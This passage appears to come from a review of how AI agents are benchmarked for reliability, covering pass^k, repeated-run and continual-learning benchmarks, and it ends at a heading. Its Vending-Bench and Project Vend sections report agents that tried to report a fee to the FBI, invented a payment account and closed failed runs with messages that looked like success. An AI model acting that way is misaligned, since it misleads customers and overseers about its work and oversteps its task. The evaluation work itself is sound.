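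Adamczewski and Bloom list five weaknesses in recent announcements of AI results in mathematics, the first four of which come from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. People announce successes but not failures. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. They don't make clear how much human mathematicians guided the work, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models rarely attempt the same problems, so nobody can compare them.

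Unreported attempts can badly mislead a reader about an agent's success rate. If a system has a 1% chance of solving any given problem, a company that tries it on 200 problems has an 87% chance of at least one success. The company can then publish an announcement that looks just like one about a system that solved the only problem it tried. OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and computer science in August 2026, and Noam Brown, a researcher there, acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many.

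A correct answer can mislead readers about a system's ability if a solution already existed. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had actually found solutions in published papers, which is useful but different from solving an open problem. Choosing problems that are still open reduces this risk, though Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a new solution may mostly recombine existing ideas.

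A report of a single success should therefore disclose:

- exactly what the agent achieved and how someone checked it, with enough of the proof, data or records for others to check it again;
- how many times the developers attempted this task, including attempts with other versions or setups, and which other tasks they tried;
- whether they chose the task before or after seeing any results;
- how much time and money each attempt was allowed, and what all of them cost together;
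- what people contributed, including the prompts, any hints or examples, and any selection among the agent's outputs;
- which model and harness they used, and what made the test environment easier or harder than the real one;
- what the model could have learned about the answer from its training data, its tools or its users.

Different claims require different items from this list. The first item is enough to accept a theorem, even if the developers disclose nothing else. Readers also need the items on human help and earlier solutions to credit the model with finding the proof by itself, and the number of attempts to predict whether it will succeed again. A safety assessor should take the danger seriously after one confirmed network takeover, even before anyone has counted the failures. The enzyme claim is harder for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic's scientists didn't publish their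 exact prompts and readers must rely on the company's own account of what it used to train Claude.

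## Experiments that repeat the same task

One confirmed success is of little use to a company that wants an agent to answer its customers. Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, the benchmark that introduced pass^k, with such companies in mind.

In each τ-bench task, the agent works for an online shop or an airline. It has domain rules to follow and tools for reading and changing the records, and it talks to a customer played by a second language model. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money. The designers wrote the instructions so that only one final state of the database would be correct. The agent passes if it reaches that state and its messages contain the figures she asked for. The wording of its replies and the order of its lookups don't affect whether it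 passes.

GPT-4o was the best of twelve models, but its pass^8 on the retail tasks was only about 25%. One of its failures shows that a single early choice can decide whether an attempt passes. A customer wanted to exchange two items, and the shop's rules allow only one exchange per order, so the agent needed to collect both requests first. It exchanged one item straight away and then couldn't exchange the other.

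### Steady models and erratic ones

Li and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a much larger scale in 2026. Their Thinkingbox-Bench has 507 tasks set in five fictional companies: a shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk, and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Each of 18 models attempted every task twenty times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. A run passes only if the final database exactly matches the expected one. In 30 of the tasks, the agent's last message must also meet a condition, such as not revealing confidential information about a hotel.

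A less strict grader would have given very different results. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed runs from twelve of the models. In about 81% of them, the agent had changed some records and ended with a normal closing message, so anyone who read only that message could easily have thought the task was done.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
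|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% | 44 | 386 | 77 |

Li and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5's fall from 66.5% to 47.5% as steep, but it could also be called very shallow. If the model had a 66.5% chance on every task, its pass^20 would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%, and it would probably not have a perfect record on even one of the 507 tasks. It had a perfect record on 241. Claude Opus 5 therefore completes a large share of the tasks reliably, and most of its failures come from tasks that it fails often or always.

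GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Astra usually gets the same result every time it attempts a task, while Kimi-K3 usually doesn't. Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20. Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 of all 18 models, but it succeeded on every attempt for only 68 tasks. Astra would therefore suit a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised, while Kimi-K3 would suit a developer who can check the results and retry.

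It is less obvious which of them is more capable. Kimi-K3 failed all twenty runs on only 31 tasks, so it must have passed at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed and at least 116 of the 147 that Astra never passed, which shows that those tasks are possible. On the episode view, Kimi-K3 has shown that it can do 476 of the 507 tasks, compared with 401 for Claude Opus 5.

But some of those successes may be guesses. Suppose a task depends on whether a customer qualifies for a refund, and the model can't tell. If it guesses at random each time, it will almost certainly pass at least one of twenty runs, but it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. A perfect record is therefore strong evidence against random guessing, while a single pass is hardly any evidence against it. The consistent failures are also ambiguous. A model that misreads one rule the same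 way every time will fail every task that depends on it, but it might pass all twenty runs if one sentence in the prompt were clearer.

The counts of perfect records contain errors in both directions. A model with a true success rate of 95% on a task will pass all twenty runs about 36% of the time, so some of the 241 tasks would probably show a failure if the testers repeated the experiment. Li and colleagues also count crashes and connection errors as failed runs. If such errors caused one run in 200 to fail, a model that never made a mistake would lose its perfect record on almost 10% of the tasks.

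### How the formula changes the score

Most of the published pass^20 figures come from the plug-in formula, which raises a task's observed success rate to the power 20. Li and colleagues chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with even one failure in twenty runs, so it can't distinguish between weak models. Under the plug-in formula, a task with nineteen successes in twenty runs scores 0.36, compared with 1 for a task with no failures.

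This can raise a score substantially. GPT-5.2's published pass^20 is 11.75%, although it passed all twenty runs on only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%. Kimi-K3's published score is 17.6% instead of 13.4%. The choice of formula also changes the order of two models. The published figures put Kimi-K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus passed all twenty runs on 70 tasks and Kimi-K3 did so on 68.

Claude Opus 5's published figure seems to be an exception. Its 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507, and the plug-in formula would have given a higher figure if the model had passed any tasks eighteen or nineteen times. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 47.5% to 45.6% on the exact counts and by 47.5% to 46.9% on the published figures. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points when applied to new tasks of this kind, so the results don't establish which model is steadier.

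### Consistency in more than the outcome

Two successful runs can still differ in ways that a user cares about. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, reduced from 50 tasks to 26 because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

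The measure of outcome consistency, (2p̂ − 1)², is biased upward when the number of runs is small. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0. With five runs, though, its expected score is 0.2, because exactly half of the runs can't succeed and sometimes all five agree by chance. Low scores therefore somewhat overstate the agent's consistency, though this affects every model with the same number of runs.

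The consistency group also includes measures of the actions the agent takes. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, but on the next attempt runs the tests first, then reads and edits the file. The agent scores 1 for the distribution of its actions because it used the same types of action in the same proportions. Turning the second sequence into the first takes two changes (removing the test from the start and adding one at the end). That is two-thirds of the sequence's length, so the score for order is 1 minus two-thirds, or 0.33. Another measure compares the time, money and computation the runs used.

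Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low across the board. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, and their costs fluctuated widely, especially on GAIA. Over 24 months of new models, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, even though accuracy rose a great deal. (The overall score leaves safety out, because a rare disaster would disappear in an average.)

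Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Another possible explanation is that an agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent, so a weak model can score well on consistency by failing the hard tasks on every run. The same effect could help explain why, on GAIA, some models became more consistent as the tasks got harder and others became less so.

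Whether an agent should take the same path every time is debatable. An auditor will want it to, and someone who has to undo its changes may too. But five successes by different routes are arguably better evidence of what the agent can do than five by the same route, because they make it less likely that the agent depends on a single trick. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied paths can be useful and let users leave this measure out.

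They also answer the objection that reliability needs no separate measure because a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent. They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. Still, the possible range of consistency narrows as accuracy nears 100%. At 60% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1 given enough runs, but it can't be below 0.64 at 90% or below 0.96 at 99%. Accuracy and consistency will therefore separate agents less and less on any benchmark that agents come close to solving, and the two measures will diverge again on a harder one.

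Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time, but its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts, is below 2%. Real agents often recover, so this is close to a worst case. Still, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse on retail tasks that required more changes to the database, and that it sometimes stopped too early. For example, one customer wanted to correct a wrong address in all her orders, but the agent checked only one.

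### Why an agent fails at what it has already done

None of these results explains why an agent that can do a task sometimes fails at it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tests randomness, unclear instructions and changing plans as possible causes. The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software, and the main comparisons use three runs per task.

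Removing randomness from three smaller models did not make them reliable. The researchers made the models always choose their most probable next token and prevented other traffic on the server from affecting the calculation, but all three models still passed many tasks in some runs and failed them in others. The share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. Small differences in what appeared on the screen were evidently enough to make the agents act differently.

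The experiments on larger models gave these results for pass^3:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Original tasks, with cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, after one revision of the plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

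Clearer instructions made a large difference for GPT-5 and a smaller one for the others. Suppose a task says to export a report as a PDF, and the grader accepts the file only if it is on the desktop. An agent that saves it in a different sensible place each time will pass some runs and fail others, so it looks unreliable even though the task never said where to save the file. The researchers consulted the grader's code when writing the clearer versions, so the improvement suggests that a fair amount of the measured inconsistency came from a mismatch between the original instructions and what the grader checked.

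Real users also give vague instructions, and a good assistant would ask what they meant. In another test, a simulated user told the agent what it had got wrong and let it try again, up to five times. Kimi's pass^3 rose to 63.4%, compared with 49.6% when the agent learned only that it had failed. But the simulated user knew how the grader had judged each attempt, while a real user might not notice a mistake until much later.

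The evidence on plans is more mixed. The researchers used a program to compare several earlier runs of a task, then gave the agent a plan based on what had worked and what had gone wrong. GPT-5 did better on repeated runs, but its single-run success rate also rose, from 68.1% to 72.5% after two rounds, so it may have become better at the tasks and not just steadier. Kimi gives clearer evidence of a gain in steadiness, because its single-run rate rose by less than a point over the two rounds while its pass^3 rose by more than four. Claude did slightly worse with the plans, possibly because it often solved tasks by writing code, and the comparison program had trouble detecting what the code did.

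The three smaller models also tried following a fixed plan written before they started. Two of them did little or no better than in their ordinary runs. This fits Makowski's criticism of planning theories that put too much weight on persistence. Sticking to a plan makes an agent more reliable only if the plan is good and the agent can adapt it when the screen looks different.

### When the customer varies

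In tasks with a simulated customer, part of the variation between runs comes from the customer. Yao and colleagues set GPT-4o to choose its most probable words and let the simulated customer choose its words more freely. GPT-4o's low pass^8 therefore mainly measures how well it handles eight differently worded versions of the same customer. This is a fair test, since real customers differ at least as much, but it doesn't measure how much the agent's behavior varies in identical situations.

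Simulated customers can also make mistakes. In one τ-bench run, the customer wanted a less bright lamp that ran on an AC adapter, the agent picked the wrong one, and the customer agreed without checking. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers do this too. Typos and ambiguities in the customer's instructions are harder to justify in a benchmark. Yao and colleagues reviewed 40 failed GPT-4o runs by hand and traced 4 to such errors.

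Li and colleagues studied the problem more thoroughly. In Thinkingbox-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini plays every customer. The opening message never changes, but the model generates each later message afresh, with instructions to use only the facts it has. Two language models reviewed 19,390 of these later messages and flagged 6.3% for making a significant unsupported claim or contradicting earlier facts. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with the models on every cleared message but only about half of the flagged ones, so the true error rate is probably lower than 6.3%.

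The reviewing models flagged errors in 0.4% of the messages that simulated customers sent to Qwen3.6-27B and 24% of those they sent to GPT-5.2, even though the simulator and its instructions were the same. The rates presumably differed because the agents asked different questions. A customer pressed for an order number she doesn't have, for example, may invent one. Testers therefore can't assume that the customer's mistakes affect all agents equally.

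Agents also differ in how much they interact with the customer. In 1,000 sampled conversations, Claude Opus 5 received 527 customer messages after the opening one, while GLM-5.1 received 2,762. An agent that looks things up instead of asking the customer will encounter less variation, which could make its results more consistent. This can't fully explain Claude Opus 5's record, because GPT-5.4 received even fewer messages and was perfect on only about half as many tasks.

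Testers could separate the two sources by saving a conversation just after a customer's message and restarting only the agent from that point many times. Any differences in what follows would then come from the agent. They could then reword the customer's message and measure how much the results vary. They would also need more difficult customers. In Thinkingbox-Bench, the customer never misremembers a fact, changes her mind or loses patience, so even twenty passes out of twenty show only that an agent can handle an easy customer.

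### A perfect record without looking

Repeated success can mean very little if nothing important changes between runs. The old Atari games are an extreme case. In their standard research version, the same actions from the same starting point used to produce exactly the same game. A program could search for a sequence of button presses that scored well, store it and play it back. It would get the same high score every time without looking at the screen, and its pass^k would equal its pass@1 for any k. The stored sequence is still a policy by the reinforcement-learning definition, even though it ignores its observations.

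Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018). At each step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. A sequence with twenty changes of action then runs unaltered only about 0.3% of the time. Unlike a stored sequence, a player who watches the screen can correct for a jump that came slightly late. When they tested a method that worked by finding such sequences with sticky actions turned on, its scores collapsed.

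Gupta's ReliabilityBench tests language-model agents in a similar way, with reworded instructions and failing tools. Even the heaviest rewording lowered one model's score by only about 9 points. In their robustness tests, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with tool faults and new data formats, but many still had trouble with paraphrases, a result they find counterintuitive. This may be because a broken tool returns an error message that prompts the agent to try something else, while an agent that misreads a sentence gets no warning.

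On this evidence, current agents aren't replaying stored sequences, but their steady results could still come from familiarity with one environment. Li and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 187 other tasks in the same simulated companies' software. Its average on the benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. This improvement doesn't establish that it would also beat Astra at a company with different software and rules.

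Rewording a request or renaming a data field also leaves the correct answer unchanged, so an agent whose habits happen to produce that answer will keep passing. Yao and colleagues learned more by deleting the domain rules from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, where the rules about baggage and refunds are fairly arbitrary, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks. Most of its retail successes apparently came from common sense about how shops work, not from reading this shop's rules. If the shop adopted an unusual rule, such as refusing all exchanges in December, an agent like this might keep making exchanges in all twenty of its runs, and a perfect record in November would not have predicted the failure.

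## Benchmarks made of linked tasks and long runs

Testers can't tell from repeated runs whether an agent learns from its mistakes, because they wipe its memory before every attempt. A shop clerk who wrongly exchanged a jacket would probably hear about it and get the next exchange right. To find out whether an agent would too, testers need a sequence of linked tasks, across which the agent might keep its notes, the conversation, or a library of "skills", which are reusable instructions it writes for itself.

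The agent that attempts task 50 is then no longer quite the agent that began. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes the change with a formula, which for a model with fixed weights becomes

(θ, sₙ₊₁) = U(θ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, sₙ is everything the harness has stored, eₙ is the latest experience, and U is the process that turns experience into stored material. The agent's behavior depends on both s and θ, so its policy can change after every task even though the weights stay fixed.

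An agent's score on late tasks alone doesn't measure how much it gained from experience. Suppose an agent passes 80% of the first ten tasks in a sequence and 70% of the last ten, which are harder. If it passes only 55% of the last ten when testers wipe its memory before each one, then experience raised its score on those tasks by 15 points, even though its score fell over the sequence.

Carrying information over from earlier steps can also do harm. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search task in which an agent had to identify someone from clues that arrived one at a time. The first clue was that the person took a B.A. at a different university from their later degrees. The agent settled on Barack Obama, although that clue fits millions of people. The next clue was that the person had named a place, and the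 agent accepted a street in San Jose named after Obama as a match. When it saw the whole question, which was about a woman, it still answered "Barack Hussein Obama II" with 95% confidence.

### Sequential against independent runs

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) is the most direct test of whether experience helps an agent. It has five streams of 100 tasks each, in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. Easier tasks and tasks that might teach something useful for later ones come first. In one condition, the agent sees the grader's feedback after each task and can write or revise its skills. In the independent condition, the agent attempts the same tasks, but the testers wipe its history and skills before each one. Each stream gets an average score between 0 and 1, and the difference between the two conditions measures how much experience helped.

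Experience raised the score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and subject. The average gain was about 0.08 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores fell slightly for GPT-4o in law and for Opus 4.7 in mathematics.

The skills seem to have contributed little. In a third condition, the two stronger models had access to the earlier tasks and feedback but couldn't write skills. They averaged 0.585 across three subjects, compared with 0.582 with skills and 0.469 in independent runs. Skills helped somewhat when a task had one exact answer, but the models usually did better without them on open-ended questions. GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, apparently because many were too specific to one task.

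Some of the gain may also have come from learning the answer format the grader expected. On healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 32% in independent runs to 86% in the stream. It seems more likely that the model learned the format than that it learned so much medicine from a hundred tasks. Learning how answers should be presented is useful at work too, but it is a different ability from getting better at medicine. The testers could separate the two by giving the independent agent a page of instructions about the format.

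### Gains that must pass through memory

An agent can improve without storing anything if earlier tasks stay in its context. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by clearing the context between episodes. It has 26 short sequences with 204 episodes in total. In one kind of sequence, a user might tell the agent where to send invoices, correct the address in a later session, and then ask it to send an invoice without repeating the address. The agent passes only if it uses the new address and ignores the old one.

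The control is the same late episode with the same prompt, tools and grader, but without access to anything stored earlier. The score for a sequence is the difference in performance with and without that access. Other control episodes include misleading or outdated memories, to check whether the agent could have succeeded by a shortcut.

All seven models gained when the researchers ran them with a harness called Hermes. GPT-5.4 gained most, rising from 0.51 to 0.75, and MiniMax-M2.7 gained least, rising from 0.53 to 0.66. These gains are much larger than those in ContinualSkillBench, partly because many of the tasks depend on a fact, such as a new address, that the agent can only guess without its notes. The gains ranged from 0.23 to 0.37 in episodes that required remembering such facts, and from 0.03 to 0.19 in those that required repeating a technical procedure, which is closer to getting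 better at a job.

The size of a gain is also a poor guide to how good the agent is. Xue and colleagues forced Hermes to consult its memory before it answered certain questions. With MiniMax-M2.7, this raised the gain from memory from 0.13 to 0.17, the largest of any version they tested with that model. But the score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55, and the gain grew only because the score without memory fell further, from 0.53 to 0.38.

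### Streams of loosely related tasks

In ordinary use, the next task may have little to do with the last. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, took 50 tasks from each of six existing benchmarks, covering customer service, coding, web research, academic questions and the use of software tools. They compared three ways of carrying experience forward with a control in which the agent stores nothing:

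- in the isolated condition, the agent keeps its experience within a benchmark but starts afresh on the next one;
- in the sequential condition, it goes through the six benchmarks in a fixed order and keeps everything;
- in the interleaved condition, it keeps everything and the tasks arrive in a random mixture.

They tested five methods of storing experience. The agents never saw the correct answers and had to judge their own work. The table gives the average change in percentage points compared with storing nothing:

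| Model | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that a model has to be capable enough to benefit from stored experience. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score in AgentStream without it, and they suggest that an agent that frequently fails will fill its memory with bad examples. The other two benchmarks make this doubtful as a general rule. GPT-5.4 gained more than any other model in PAST-Bench, and GPT-4o, a much weaker model, gained about as much as the others in ContinualSkillBench. The quality of the feedback might be a better explanation. ContinualSkillBench gives the agent the grader's verdict, and PAST-Bench supplies the facts the agent will need, whereas an agent in AgentStream that wrongly judges that it succeeded will store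 a bad method as a good one.

The losses for GPT-5.4 are also less certain than they look, because the baseline for all fifteen of a model's comparisons (five methods in three conditions) is its score without experience, which seems to come from a single run of each task. If GPT-5.4 was lucky in that run, all fifteen comparisons would make experience look worse than it was. The average also combines opposite changes, since GPT-5.4 did worse with experience in all fifteen comparisons on AppWorld, a set of coding tasks that involve several apps, and better in all fifteen on academic questions.

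The storage method also mattered. ACE, one such method, keeps adding what it has learned to the agent's instructions. With Claude Opus 4.7, it raised the success rate on customer-service tasks from 80% to 93% when the agent stored experience from that benchmark alone. When tasks from all six benchmarks arrived mixed together, the rate fell to 72%, worse than storing nothing. Methods that look up only the notes relevant to the current task did better in the mixed stream.

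### Tasks that depend on earlier results

A stream of tasks can show whether experience helps an agent, but the agent may be able to do each task without any. He et al. built MemoryArena, a benchmark of 701 chains of 2 to 16 subtasks, in which later subtasks depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might buy a camera in one session and have to choose a lens that fits it in the next, or plan a trip for one traveler and then add others who want dinner with someone already in the group. The benchmark reports the share of subtasks passed and the share of chains that end in full success.

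When Gemini-3-Flash could see the full history of its purchases, it chose correctly in 76% of the shopping subtasks but completed only 12% of the six-item bundles. An independent 76% chance of success on each item would give a completion rate of about 19%, so the lower figure is consistent with success falling along the chain. No system completed a single group trip. He et al. found that success declined with depth in all their environments, whichever form of memory the agent used.

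The main comparison has no condition without memory, so it doesn't show how much of this decline came from forgetting. It compares ways of remembering, such as showing the agent its full history, summarizing that history or searching it for relevant passages. No method was best on every type of task. GPT-5-mini completed 6% of the web searches with the full history and 28% with a simple keyword search over it. In the shopping tasks, it passed 58% of subtasks with the full history but only 27% to 50% with the systems that summarize or reorganize it.

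*Continual Learning Exam* applies the same idea to professional work. It consists of 120 "ladders" of five levels each, and the agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one ladder, a team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, measures the effects of one bug, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security, and writes a notice to customers about chips already sold. The agent keeps its notes and skills from one ladder to the next.

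Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42% of the 600 levels. The share of ladders in which it passed each level fell from 79% at the first to 20% at the fifth, but this counts levels it never reached as failures. Of the levels it reached, it passed 62% of the second levels, 76% of the third, 67% of the fourth and 80% of the fifth, which shows no steady decline. It may have learned as it went, or the ladders on which it got further may have been easier.

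Strict grading makes long ladders even harder to complete. A submission must satisfy every item on a checklist, and the checklists average 27 items. In a sample, the grading agent agreed with people on about 97% of items. If it wrongly rejected just one correct item in 200, independently each time, a flawless submission would fail a 27-item checklist about 13% of the time, and a flawless agent would complete all five levels in about half of the ladders.

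Agents keep their memory in both of the benchmark's trials, so comparing the two doesn't test whether experience helps. In the second trial, an agent that fails a level also learns which part of the checklist it failed and can submit once more. The feedback and extra submission raised the completion rate for 16 of the 17 combinations of model and harness, with a median gain of 5 points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 27% to 40%, and Opus 5 from 42% to 48%. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of knowledge carried between ladders would require a separate comparison in which testers reset the harness before each ladder.

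### Repeated revision of one program

In EvoPolicyGym, a coding agent carries experience forward by revising a program over 128 episodes. Wang and colleagues then score the version that did best on hidden validation cases. They rank the agents in each of 16 environments and convert the ranks to a score between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.89 and finished first or second in every environment, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.75, MiniMax-M3 0.53 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.36.

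The only control, a program that acts at random, scored 0.11. Comparison with this control shows that the agents wrote useful programs, but not that they needed the feedback to write them. Graphs of the best result so far rise during the runs, but they would also rise if an agent kept writing new programs without using the feedback, since a best result can't get worse. The success rate of individual revisions is better evidence. If an agent wrote ten programs of the same average quality, the tenth would have only a one-in-ten chance of being the best. In the environments that called for new mechanisms, 41% of GPT-5.5's structural changes and 48% of Opus 4.7's set a new best, compared with 3% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

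Revisions sometimes made a program worse. In a car-racing game, GPT-5.5 removed a small steering correction because it had caused trouble on one track, then put it back when performance fell on the other tracks. A test of a single revision would have covered either the mistake or the repair, but not both.

### One long run

A single run can also be long enough for an agent's earlier decisions to affect it later. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Each of these tasks is simple, but a run could take more than 20 million tokens. Each model had five runs, and the score was the agent's net worth at the end.

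Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. A person who tried the task once finished with $844. The model's average therefore suggests competent management, even though at least one run failed.

The failures often began with a small factual error. An agent would assume that a delivery had arrived, fail to find the goods and, instead of waiting a day, conclude that something had gone badly wrong. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, noticed that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when a model broke down and when its context filled up, so lack of memory doesn't seem to have been the main cause.

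The successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the final bank balance averaged over five runs, so it doesn't show how much the runs differ.

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried something similar with real goods in 2025. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced a plan to end the discounts but resumed them within days. Each discount could look like good service within a single conversation. Only across several weeks of records was it clear that the agent had made a sensible decision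 and failed to keep to it, a kind of instability that counts as a failure of planning in Bratman's theory.

Project Vend shows that these failures can happen outside a simulation, but it had no control condition and covered only one shop. Customers also deliberately tested the agent, which most shopkeepers don't experience. The shop did better in a later phase, but by then Anthropic had changed both the model and its tools, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone.

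### Few sequences, fixed orders and high costs

Linked tasks produce many verdicts from few independent sequences. The table shows how many sequences lie behind each result.

| Benchmark | Unit of scoring | Control | Sequences per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContinualSkillBench | A stream of 100 tasks | The same tasks with memory wiped before each | 5, each in one order |
| PAST-Bench | A short sequence of episodes | The same late episodes without stored material | 26, run three times in the main comparison |
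| AgentStream | A stream of tasks from one or all of six benchmarks | The same tasks with nothing stored | 3 orders of the same tasks |
| MemoryArena | A chain of 2 to 16 subtasks | Other forms of memory | 701 |
| Continual Learning Exam | A ladder of five levels | None for memory; one submission against two | 120 ladders in one continuous stream |
| EvoPolicyGym | A run of 128 episodes | A random program | 16, one per environment |
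| Vending-Bench | A whole simulated business | One attempt by a person | 5 |

PAST-Bench and MemoryArena deal with this problem best, because their sequences are short and each starts with nothing carried over from the last. Even so, three runs of PAST-Bench were too few to show a reliable difference between two harnesses. Xue and colleagues' improved version of Hermes raised MiniMax-M2.7's gain from 0.13 to 0.15, but results varied by 0.04 to 0.06 between runs, and they don't claim a stable improvement.

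The order of the tasks can also change the result. ContinualSkillBench controls for difficulty by giving the independent agent the same tasks, but the sequential agent might have learned more or less from them in another order. AgentStream reshuffles the tasks within each benchmark and finds large differences. With one method of storage, GPT-5.4 averaged 50% on the customer-service tasks across three orders, with a spread of 36 points either way. But the model's random sampling also changes from run to run, so these differences reflect both order and chance. Testers could separate the two by running each order several times.

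These benchmarks rarely repeat their runs, mainly because of cost. Running Opus 5 through *Continual Learning Exam* once, with two submissions allowed, cost $721 and took 59 hours. Repeating that run twenty times, as Li and colleagues did with each of their office tasks, would cost over $14,000 for this one model. Good chains of tasks also take a long time to write. Each of MemoryArena's 60 mathematics and physics problems took a senior doctoral student 8 to 10 hours.

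### Finding the cause of a failure

An agent may fail at the fifth step because of something it did at the first, so Xue and colleagues examine logs of what the agent saved, read and changed. In some runs, the agent had stored the right fact but made its plan before consulting its notes. In others, it recorded a correction but read an older note in the next session. The logs can also show that equal gains have different sources. Hermes and another harness, nanobot, both gained 0.13 with MiniMax-M2.7, but nanobot's gain came mostly from tasks with corrections, and its logs matched the expected use of memory less well. A log can show that an agent read a note but not that the note made the difference, so Xue and colleagues suggest deleting or corrupting the note to see whether the agent's behavior changes.

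*Continual Learning Exam* also lets testers run a late task from a clean state, although its main experiments don't do so. Testers can start an agent at the fourth level with correct, human-prepared files from the first three, and compare the result with its result when it relies on its own earlier work.

It is also difficult to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, the software that manages its memory. Xue and colleagues tested seven models with the Hermes harness and found gains of 0.13 to 0.24. They also tested one model, MiniMax-M2.7, with five harnesses, and its results ranged from a loss of 0.08 with Agent-Zero to a gain of 0.15. At least in this comparison, the choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model. *Continual Learning Exam* ran six models with both Hermes and another harness, OpenClaw, and every model completed more levels with Hermes. The average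 difference was 11 points when two submissions were allowed.

He and colleagues found even larger differences with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its group travel plans met 89% of the travelers' requirements when it could see its full history, but only 15% when it used a memory system called Letta. In the web searches, it succeeded 6% of the time with its full history and 35% of the time with MemoRAG, a system that retrieves selected material. A tester who tried only one of these arrangements could easily have blamed the model for a failure of its memory system.

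## Audits of runs that were scored as successes

Testers can also use logs to learn how an agent succeeded. In a process audit, they keep the pass/fail verdict on each run and then study the trajectories of the runs that passed. Cherep, Singh and Maes argue for this kind of testing in *Position* (2026). They use the term "equifinality" for cases in which different behavior leads to the same outcome. For example, two negotiators may win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to two outputs, full on and full off. The controller scored as well as conventional ones on standard benchmarks, although running a real machine that way could damage it.

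### How *AgentLens* scores a run

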